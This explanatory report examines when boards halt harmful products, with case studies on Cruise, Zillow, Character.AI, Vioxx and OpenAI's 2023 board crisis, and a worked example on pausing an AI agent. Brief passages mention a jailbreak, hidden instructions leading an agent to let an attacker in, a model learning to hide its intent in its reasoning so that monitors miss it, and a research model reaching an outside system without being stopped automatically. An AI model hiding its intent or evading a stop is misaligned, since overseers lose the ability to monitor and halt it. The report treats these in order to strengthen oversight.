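On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her, and its software mistook the impact for a side-on collision. The car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, dragging her about 20 feet.

*California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reported that Cruise's cars had already been in several high-profile accidents. In August, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the cars collided with a fire engine.

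The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the company's response in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineering director told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and senior leaders knew within three hours. That afternoon the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that there was not enough data to justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record.

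They had some basis for this, because Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before this crash without injuring a pedestrian. But that record was evidence only of how often such a crash would happen. It couldn't show that a car would behave better the next time someone was trapped underneath it, and the engineers already knew this one had behaved badly.

On 3 October, Cruise's staff briefed officials by playing, or trying to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging. They did not mention the dragging aloud and waited for questions. At three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The federal road-safety agency received a copy within hours, but the DMV said it learned of the dragging only from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Journalists saw a shorter video that ended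 before the dragging. Cruise's press staff kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately, even after the company's leaders knew it had not.

The lawyers found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It had concluded that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and it later stopped its supervised and manual driving too.

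Cruise's leaders had known the main technical facts since 3 October, but the dragging had later become public and a regulator had acted. It is not known whether either company's directors had considered a halt earlier. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, which also worked for GM, quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but revealed nothing about GM's.

Vogt and several other leaders left, and Cruise laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. By then Cruise had gone more than a year without a driverless taxi service while its rival Waymo expanded, so the halt probably contributed to GM's decision.

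### Zillow's home-buying business

The board of Zillow Group, an American property company, closed a business that brought in two-thirds of its revenue because an algorithm could not predict prices well enough. The business, Zillow Offers, bought homes directly from their owners, then renovated and resold them. Zillow Group's *Form 8-K* (2021) records that the board decided on 2 November 2021 to wind it down.

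To buy at the right price, Zillow had to forecast what a home would sell for three to six months later. Zillow Group (2021) told investors on its earnings call that it aimed to finish within two percentage points of breaking even. But it made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. On a home that sold for $400,000, that is a gain of about $23,000 followed by an expected loss of $20,000 to $28,000, when the target was to stay within $8,000 of breaking even.

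The spring result was already far outside the target, but the error was profitable and Zillow kept buying homes. It bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The first public sign of trouble came on 17 October, when Bloomberg reported that Zillow had paused new offers for the rest of the year. The company blamed the pause on a labour shortage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The board closed the business 16 days after the Bloomberg report.

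Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors that the company's "observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman (2021)). He said the company could have blamed the pandemic, adjusted its models and continued, but that expecting no more surprises would be naive. Managers put errors of the size they had seen into their financial model and found that a business large enough to be profitable had a high chance of eventually endangering the whole company.

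Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304.4 million. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it had already agreed to buy, and to spend $175 million to $230 million on closing the home-buying business. Together, these came to roughly $720 million to $800 million. About a quarter of its employees lost their jobs, and the shares were down 19% the next morning, according to RTTNews' *Zillow Tanks 20% On Quarterly Results, To Wind Down Zillow Offers*. The company still planned to complete the purchases it had agreed to.

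Zillow's decision to close Zillow Offers was easier than the unit's share of revenue suggests. Zillow Group (2021) reported that the segment containing Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, while its internet business made a profit of $130 million. The algorithm was also hurting the company itself, so the damage appeared in the quarterly accounts that directors read. If an AI system endangers people outside the company, the danger may not appear in the accounts until someone sues.

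### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024, arguing that it had made a dangerous product and marketed it to children. Character.AI added warnings and later built a more restricted model for teenagers, but it still let them chat.

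Legal and political pressure grew over the following year. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. More families sued in September, including the parents of a 13-year-old Colorado girl who had died in 2023. That same month the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors.

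Character.AI announced its own ban the next day, 372 days after Garcia sued. It first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then reduced the limit until the ban was complete on 25 November. This gave teenagers who had become attached to a chatbot some time to adjust. The company said reporters and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers even when content filters work. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, presented the decision publicly, but the board's role in it is not publicly known.

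No court had found that a chatbot caused a death, and the lawsuits did not change that. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The lawsuits mattered mainly because they made the conversations public and exposed the company to large damages. The transcripts could show what a chatbot had written to a child in distress, but not whether the child would otherwise have lived.

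The ban also cost Character.AI fairly little. The company said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, and it expected a revenue run rate of about $50 million by the end of 2025. If minors spent as much as adults, the ban would cost at most about $5 million a year, and minors probably spent less.

### Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx

Medicine has a better way than lawsuits to find out whether a product is causing harm. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and by 2003 the drug brought in $2.5 billion a year, about 11% of Merck's sales.

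The first serious warning came in 2000 from a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 arthritis patients took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. The Vioxx group had about five times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen might have protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. Vioxx also caused fewer serious stomach problems, so withdrawing it would have hurt some patients. In 2002 the US drug regulator had Merck add the heart findings to the drug's label, and sales continued.

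Merck ran another trial, APPROVe, to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. About half of its 2,586 patients took a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Patients on Vioxx had these problems at 1.92 times the rate of the others. The difference amounts to about one extra case for every 140 people who take the drug for a year.

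In September 2004, a board of outside experts monitoring the trial's safety results recommended stopping the trial early. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September, about a week after its executives heard the results and four and a half years after VIGOR. Merck's shares lost more than a quarter of their value that day. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits.

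Merck stopped selling Vioxx over a much smaller increase in risk than the one it had attributed to the comparison drug in 2000. The later trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo, so Merck could no longer use that explanation.

AI companies could collect similar evidence, because they already assign users to different versions of a product in A/B tests. In April 2025, OpenAI used its tests to find out which version people liked. A company could also measure whether a version left people more isolated or distressed, and let outside experts monitor the results and recommend a halt. No large AI company is publicly known to have a monitoring board of this kind for a product in use. The method would work for common harms such as emotional dependence, but not for a rare catastrophe, which might never occur during the test.

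### The cases compared

We measure the time to a halt from the first warning with a known date. For the GPT-4o update and Fable 5, we measure from the launch because the dates of the first warnings are not public.

| Product | First warning | Evidence that decided it | Who decided | Time to halt | Cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' unease | Users' reactions after launch | OpenAI; board's part unknown | 4 days | No figure | Behavioural faults can block a launch |
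| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Amazon researchers' report | A narrow jailbreak | US government | 3 days | No figure | Return after about 18 days with a new classifier |
| Cruise, 2023 | Crash on 2 October, after earlier accidents | The dragging, and the DMV's finding of misrepresentation | California DMV, then Cruise | 22 days; 24 nationwide | About 900 jobs | GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Pause in new offers | Pricing errors far outside the target | Zillow's board | 16 days | About $720 million to $800 million | Permanent closure |
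| Character.AI for under-18s, 2025 | Garcia's lawsuit | More lawsuits and political pressure | Character.AI; board's part unknown | 372 days to the announcement; 399 to the full ban | Open-ended chat with under 10% of users | Settlements in 2026 |
| Vioxx, 2004 | VIGOR trial | Placebo-controlled trial | Merck, after the monitoring board's advice | About 4.5 years | $2.5 billion in annual sales | $4.85 billion settlement |

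### Do boards wait for public harm?

People often claim that boards act on harm that is documented, public and attributable to the product, and rarely on forecasts. These cases support much of that claim, although Zillow's is the only one in which the board is publicly known to have made the decision itself.

By the morning after the crash, Cruise's leaders had a documented injury and knew that their own car had made it worse by dragging the victim, but the public had not yet learned of the dragging. They kept the cars running until it became public and the DMV acted. Merck had published data on the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial but could still dispute their cause. Character.AI also disputed its responsibility, and it took several more lawsuits and the threat of legislation to bring about a ban.

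Companies also want more evidence when a halt would cost them more. OpenAI acted within days on users' complaints, without a documented injury, when it could switch to an older version of GPT-4o at little cost. Merck took years to act when it stood to lose $2.5 billion in annual sales. A board that wants to act on weaker evidence can therefore make a halt less expensive, for example by keeping the previous version ready for use.

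The Fable 5 suspension fits the claim least. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the government acted on the possibility that the jailbreak would help attackers. But Anthropic's board did not choose the halt, and the company would have kept the model on sale if the government had let it. The case better supports the idea that officials who don't depend on a product's revenue will stop it on weaker evidence than the company would.

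These six cases, like the halts before release, are too few to establish a general rule. Companies may also have quietly stopped other products before anyone was hurt, and those decisions would be hard to find.

Zillow's board acted partly on a forecast. The company had a documented loss of $304.4 million, but the board closed the business because managers expected similar errors to threaten the whole company as the business grew. The directors could trust that forecast because it was based on errors the company had already measured, and because they could compare the likely losses with the likely profits in dollars.

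## Weighing revenue against an uncertain risk and writing the decision

The directors of an AI company can weigh losses against profits as Zillow's did, but with much less reliable numbers. A halt is worth its cost if that cost is lower than the harm the directors expect it to prevent. To estimate that harm, they multiply the probability that the fault is real (p) by the chance that a real fault causes serious harm before engineers fix it (q), and then by the size of the harm (H). If C is the cost of halting, they should halt when:

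C < p × q × H

Directors usually know C fairly well but know very little about p, so it is more useful to calculate how likely the fault must be for a halt to be worthwhile. That break-even probability is C ÷ (q × H).

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages its customers' computer networks. An engineer suspects that instructions hidden in a document could make the agent let an attacker in. The company and all its numbers are invented.

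The agent brings in $12 million in revenue a day at a 60% margin, so each day of suspension costs the company $7.2 million in profit. Engineers need 21 days to fix the fault, so the lost profit comes to $151 million. Credits and lost customers add $40 million, for a total of about $191 million.

If the fault is real and the agent stays on, there is a 20% chance of a serious incident during those 21 days. An incident would cost the company $2 billion and would cost outsiders, such as the customers' own clients, $15 billion.

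If the directors count only the company's loss, the expected harm from a real fault is 20% of $2 billion, or $400 million. The break-even probability is 191 ÷ 400, so they should halt if the fault is at least 48% likely. If they also count outsiders' losses, the expected harm is 20% of $17 billion, or $3.4 billion, and they should halt if the fault is at least 5.6% likely.

Two directors could therefore agree that the fault is 20% likely and still vote differently without either miscalculating, because how much evidence each needs to support a halt depends on whose harm they count.

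The directors of a public benefit corporation can consider the interests of people outside the company, but Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form does not align directors' incentives with the public interest. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

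Lawsuits can narrow the gap between the two counts. Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models caused, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If courts made the invented company pay for outsiders' full $15 billion loss, its own break-even would also fall to 5.6%. But a company can't pay more than it has, and many victims would struggle to prove their case.

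### A short pause for a test

The directors may be able to find out more before they commit to a 21-day pause. Suppose a three-day pause, costing $21.6 million, gives engineers time to run a test that catches 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound systems. The directors initially put the probability of the fault at 10%. This estimate is above one break-even point and below the other, so they disagree about what to do.

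Suppose there were 1,000 systems in the same position, 100 of them faulty and 900 sound. The test would flag 90 of the faulty systems and 45 of the sound ones, so a flagged system would have a 90 in 135 chance of being faulty, or 67%. It would clear 10 faulty systems and 855 sound ones, so a cleared system would have a 1.2% chance of being faulty. Because 67% is above both break-evens and 1.2% is below both, the directors now agree whatever the result.

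For simplicity, this calculation uses the same break-even points before and after the test. If engineers work on the fix during the pause, only 18 days remain, so both the cost of halting and the chance of an incident are lower. If the risk is spread evenly over the 21 days, the break-even points become 49% and 5.7%, which does not change the result here.

The two groups of directors would still disagree about whether to pay for the pause. Those who count only the company's loss would expect to lose $40 million by carrying on without a test. Pausing to test would cost about $51 million on average: $21.6 million for the pause, $26 million for the suspensions that follow positive results, and $4 million for faults the test misses. These directors would rather test while the agent stays on sale, because three more days of exposure cost the company only about $6 million on average.

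If the board counts outsiders, those three days of exposure cost about $53 million, so the pause is cheap by comparison. On this count, pausing to test costs an average of about $81 million, compared with $191 million for immediately suspending the agent for 21 days without a test.

A pause can also give engineers time to design new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had missed in a long-running model some staff were using. The company paused their access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access.

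### Where the method fails

The table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates how likely the fault must be before the company should halt.

| Assumption | Counting only the company's loss | Counting outsiders too |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 48% | 5.6% |
| The suspension saves no running costs | 73% | 8.6% |
| The chance of an incident is 5%, not 20% | Never | 22% |
| Half the risk to outsiders moves to a rival's product | 48% | 10% |
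| A real fault also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm to outsiders | 48% | 1.4% |

The probabilities are the weakest part of the method. Nobody has counted how often similar faults lead to an incident, so 20% and 5% could both be honest guesses. But if a board that counts harm to outsiders sees a 10% chance that the fault exists, choosing 5% instead of 20% reverses its decision. Anthropic tells investors that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves judgement calls, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Directors should ask for a range instead of a single figure, and check whether their decision depends on which estimate within it they trust.

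The cost of halting is also uncertain. The 60% margin holds only if the company stops paying for computing when it stops selling. Many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit, so its finance department could underestimate the cost of a halt if it used the ordinary margin.

A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't distinguish reversible from irreversible harm unless someone puts a price on the difference. The company can lift a mistaken suspension next week, but it can't undo a death. Very large harms can also dominate the result. In the last row of the table, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe reduces the break-even to 1.4%, so a negative test barely justifies carrying on. At 2 in 1,000, the break-even is 0.8% and the company should halt even after a negative test, though no available evidence can distinguish those two chances.

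Two tests can also miss the same faults. If two independent tests of the kind described above both clear the system, the probability of a fault falls from 10% to about 0.1%. If the second test misses exactly the same faults as the first, the probability stays at 1.2%, the same as after one test. Directors who hear that two tests found no fault could then underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly ten.

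Several of an AI company's tests could easily be wrong for the same reason, because they may all rely on reading the model's reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI found a model can learn to hide its intent in that reasoning. Such a model would probably fool all of these tests. Directors should therefore ask what would make the tests wrong at the same time.

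Rivals who continue make a halt less useful. Customers may move to a product with the same fault, and then some of the harm happens anyway. Anthropic also warned investors that an incident at any leading AI company could damage its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. So a company that halts alone pays the full cost and remains exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. (Zvi Mowshowitz also writes as thezvi.)

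The argument about rivals is weaker for a fault in one company's product than for a danger common to the industry. If hidden instructions fool only this company's agent, customers who switch to another are safer. The directors should ask whether anyone has tried the attack on a rival's product before giving the argument much weight.

### Directors and staff who own shares

The people who supply the numbers and vote on the halt may lose money if the share price falls. There is some evidence that pay tied to the share price affects safety. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies that paid their chief executives more in stock options were more likely to recall products later. Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a finding that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%.

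A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Its holder gains if the shares rise above that price but owes nothing if they fall below it, which can make a gamble attractive. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) explains that boards often want this effect because they expect chief executives to be too cautious. So the study may partly show that boards with risky plans grant more options. Wowak and colleagues also found a weaker link at companies run by their founders, as Anthropic is.

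At Anthropic, the bigger issue is how much stock its leaders already own. Another Financial Express article, *Anthropic IPO*, puts Dario Amodei's holding after the offering at about 237 million shares. They would be worth about $17.6 billion at $74 each, the middle of the price range given in Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. If a halt cut that price by 10%, Amodei would lose nearly $1.8 billion on paper, and Vas Narasimhan, an outside director with about 176,000 shares, would lose $1.3 million.

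Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 that let him buy shares at $1.30. With the shares at $74, the options gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do, so the same 10% fall would reduce their value by about $100 million. His department would presumably estimate the cost of a halt for the board.

From 2027, Anthropic's outside directors will each receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive only cash, but they do not vote on a halt.

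Owning shares gives directors a financial reason to avoid disasters that would hurt the company, but not to avoid harm that falls only on others. In the worked example, it gives them a reason to favour the 48% break-even over the 5.6% one. Delaware's courts generally regard share ownership as a sign that directors and shareholders have the same interests. Directors with ordinary holdings would therefore seldom lose the protection of the business judgment rule, even though their interests conflict with the public's.

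A board can reduce the problem by paying the members of its safety committee entirely in cash and letting that committee decide whether to halt a system. It can also require everyone who estimates a cost or probability to state what they own. Some staff go further voluntarily. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has pledged to donate his equity.

### The case for a fixed threshold

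A board could avoid these calculations by fixing a threshold in advance and halting any system that crosses it, whatever the cost. OpenAI's High capability threshold is a milder version of this.

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that people estimate risk badly when they know which answer they want. By the time a warning reaches the board, everyone knows how much revenue is at stake. A manager who wants to keep the product running only has to argue for a 5% chance of an incident instead of 20%, and nobody can prove the manager wrong. When the board sets the threshold a year in advance, nobody knows which product it will stop. Staff and outsiders can also see when a company breaks a published threshold, but they can't see a biased estimate in a confidential board paper.

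Defenders of the calculation can reply that a threshold depends on the same guesses, made earlier and with less information. It covers only the dangers foreseen when it was written, and OpenAI's thresholds did not cover the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. A threshold also leaves plenty of room for judgement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on whether its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group then assesses the remaining risk. A company can also rewrite a threshold that becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

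The case for a fixed rule is much stronger for the first few days of a halt than for the whole halt. In the worked example, if the directors count harm to outsiders, pausing for three days to test is better than carrying on untested whenever the fault is more than about 1% likely. Almost any credible warning would meet that standard, so the board would gain little by arguing about probabilities first. It could make the short pause automatic after any serious fault that a second engineer can reproduce, then use the cost comparison to decide what happens next. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts already works much the same way.

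### What the written decision contains

A vote to "suspend the product until it is safe" leaves managers to decide nearly everything that matters. The table shows what the invented company's directors could write instead.

| Item | Wording for the invented product |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every version of the network agent, for all customers and for our own staff, except tests of this fault in isolation |
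| Effective time | 18:00 UTC today. Tasks in progress stop at that time, and on-call engineers take them over |
| Exemptions | Hospitals and emergency services may use the agent for 72 more hours, if a person approves every change it makes |
| Who informs others | The head of customer support tells customers, the general counsel tells regulators, and the chief financial officer tells investors |
| Restart condition | Two teams, working separately, each make 1,000 new attempts to exploit the repaired version, and none succeeds |
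| Who certifies it | The head of safety and a named outside assessor, both in writing |
| Expiry | This decision expires in 21 days. The directors meet two days earlier to end, change or renew it. The agent stays off until they have voted |
| Proof of the stop | By midnight, an engineer from another team confirms in writing that the agent can no longer act on any customer's network |

Exemptions are for users whom the halt itself would harm. A hospital that relies on the agent to keep its network running could lose access to patient records if the agent stopped without warning. But each exemption leaves some of the danger in place, so it needs its own conditions and an end date.

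The board may also need to exempt work on fixing the fault, since stopping that work would prolong the halt. During its August pause, OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into more secure environments while many other workloads remained paused, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

At a listed company, investors should hear of the halt at the same time as customers, because news that reaches thousands of customers will reach traders within minutes. The decision should also bar anyone who knows about the halt from trading the company's shares before the announcement. Some regulators set their own deadlines, so the general counsel needs to know the hour the halt takes effect.

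The restart condition should be a test that the repaired system could fail. If none of the 1,000 attempts in the table succeeds, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attempts would work. An attacker who can try thousands of times might still get in. The directors could ask for more test attempts, or for a second safeguard that limits the damage when an attack succeeds.

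The certifier must be able to examine the version that customers will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a jailbreak that worked across GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. A board that names an outside certifier in its decision should therefore promise the access and time the work needs.

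The expiry date makes directors review the evidence, so that a halt doesn't continue just because nobody has raised the subject. They should compare only future costs and risks, since no decision can recover the money already lost. Keeping the agent off until the directors vote means that managers who opposed the halt can't simply wait for an automatic restart at expiry.

The directors also need proof that the stop has worked. When an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot in September, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said there had been confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. On 9 November, it announced Control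 Room, with its 35-second limit for research workloads, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

A product that customers already use may be harder to stop, because an agent may have queued changes or passed tasks to other programs. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for network operators. Staff give a test agent several harmless tasks and withdraw its permission halfway through. Someone independent then checks that the queued changes and delegated tasks stopped and that the logs recorded what happened. In *The Board’s Next AI Question*, Tsipursky urges directors to ask managers for the results of such tests. They should ask before a warning arrives, while engineers still have time to repair a stop command that fails.

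## When a board's decision does not hold

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and within five days they agreed to take him back. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but they reversed the decision because almost everyone they needed to run the company refused to accept it.

The directors removed the chief executive but did not halt any system, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. The case is still relevant because a board may have to dismiss a chief executive who refuses to carry out a halt, and this is the best-documented attempt to dismiss a chief executive at a leading AI company.

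### What the directors had before the vote

At the time, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business directly, and its directors chose their own successors, so investors could not remove them. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman: Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo, the management scientist Tasha McCauley, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board.

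Sutskever had been considering the dismissal, which looked sudden from outside, for at least a year. He said so under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", and had set it out at the board's request in a document that ran to 52 pages, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

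Toner said in 2024 that two executives had also complained to the board about Altman and supplied screenshots and other documents. By October 2023, the directors were seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. Toner also said Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company (Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*).

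Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Keach Hagey, who wrote *The Optimist*, reported that Sutskever's document included this incident. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer put the accusations of dishonesty to Altman at the trial, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it.

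### The five days

At noon on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, had only a few minutes' notice. It publicly backed the new leadership that day but privately pressed the directors to reinstate Altman.

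Other investors, led by Thrive Capital, campaigned for the same thing. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Many employees therefore stood to lose a large payment within weeks if the company collapsed.

Over the weekend, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. Toner, one of the directors, answered that its destruction could be consistent with their mission. The remark made the board look reckless. She later said she was responding to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*.

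On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team. After the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" by the idea.

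On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, though Sutskever had written the case for dismissing Altman and voted to dismiss him. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that he told the court the company would otherwise have been destroyed, and that he called his reversal a "Hail Mary".

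The board gave in by 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and every director except D'Angelo left. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

### What the review and the trial added

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

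Toner agrees with the first of these conclusions, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that the decision was about trust and not AI safety. The decision is still relevant to safety, because she also says Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Directors need to be able to believe the chief executive's account of a test to decide sensibly whether to halt the system.

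The trial testimony supports the criticism of how the directors handled the decision. Sutskever said the process "seemed rushed". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the episode "amateur city" and said nobody had ever given him a clear explanation. Murati, whom the directors had chosen as interim leader, did not support the decision she was supposed to carry out. She testified that Altman had sown distrust among executives and sometimes deceived her, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

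These witnesses testified under oath, but they had their own interests. Sutskever and Murati now run companies that compete with OpenAI, and Sutskever still holds OpenAI shares that he valued at about $7 billion in May. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May (Fortune, 2026). His suit was about OpenAI's change into a profit-making company, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

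### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter, both of Harvard Law School, use the case to argue that a board like OpenAI's can do too much as well as too little. They call its members "self-appointed mission guardians," people who can override investors for a social mission and who answer only to themselves. Such guardians may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. Fried and Reiter name this danger after the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the only other company they found with guardians whom investors could not remove.

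When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the company a board of eleven directors, nine of whom chose their own colleagues and successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled disputes in private. The directors say, for example, that Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected.

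In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the board objected to sales in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Unilever, its parent company, opposed the decision. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by making him the permanent owner of the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

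The directors sued Unilever twice. In late 2025, Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

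Fried and Reiter's account of the outcome is convincing, but their estimate of the cost to Unilever is less so. They point out that the company lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and rising commodity prices caused the fall, according to the news headline they cite. The directors did gain something from their first lawsuit, which Unilever settled by promising to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

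### Too much or too little?

Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's dismissal of Altman nearly wiped out its investors and may have made the company less safe. Altman returned, while most of the directors left at once and Murati and Sutskever left later. Fried and Reiter think the same thing could happen again, because the 2025 reorganisation still leaves the nonprofit's directors in control.

Another clash between OpenAI's board and the company's commercial interests seems unlikely soon. The current directors were presumably chosen because people expected them to act differently from their predecessors. Holding OpenAI back would also protect the public less now that rivals have caught up, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. In the longer run, the risk of a clash will probably grow as directors and circumstances change. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000,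 few people would have predicted that the ice-cream company's board would later fight its owner over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

They consider Anthropic safer for investors, mainly because a large enough majority of stockholders can rewrite the trust that elects most of its directors. They also found a less familiar limit in the company's charter from before the share sale. Some decisions could require the approval of 61% of the directors or the consent of one particular director elected by investors. The trust had chosen four of the seven directors, or 57%, too few to reach that threshold on their own. Investor agreements of this kind usually end when a company lists its shares, so the limit may no longer apply.

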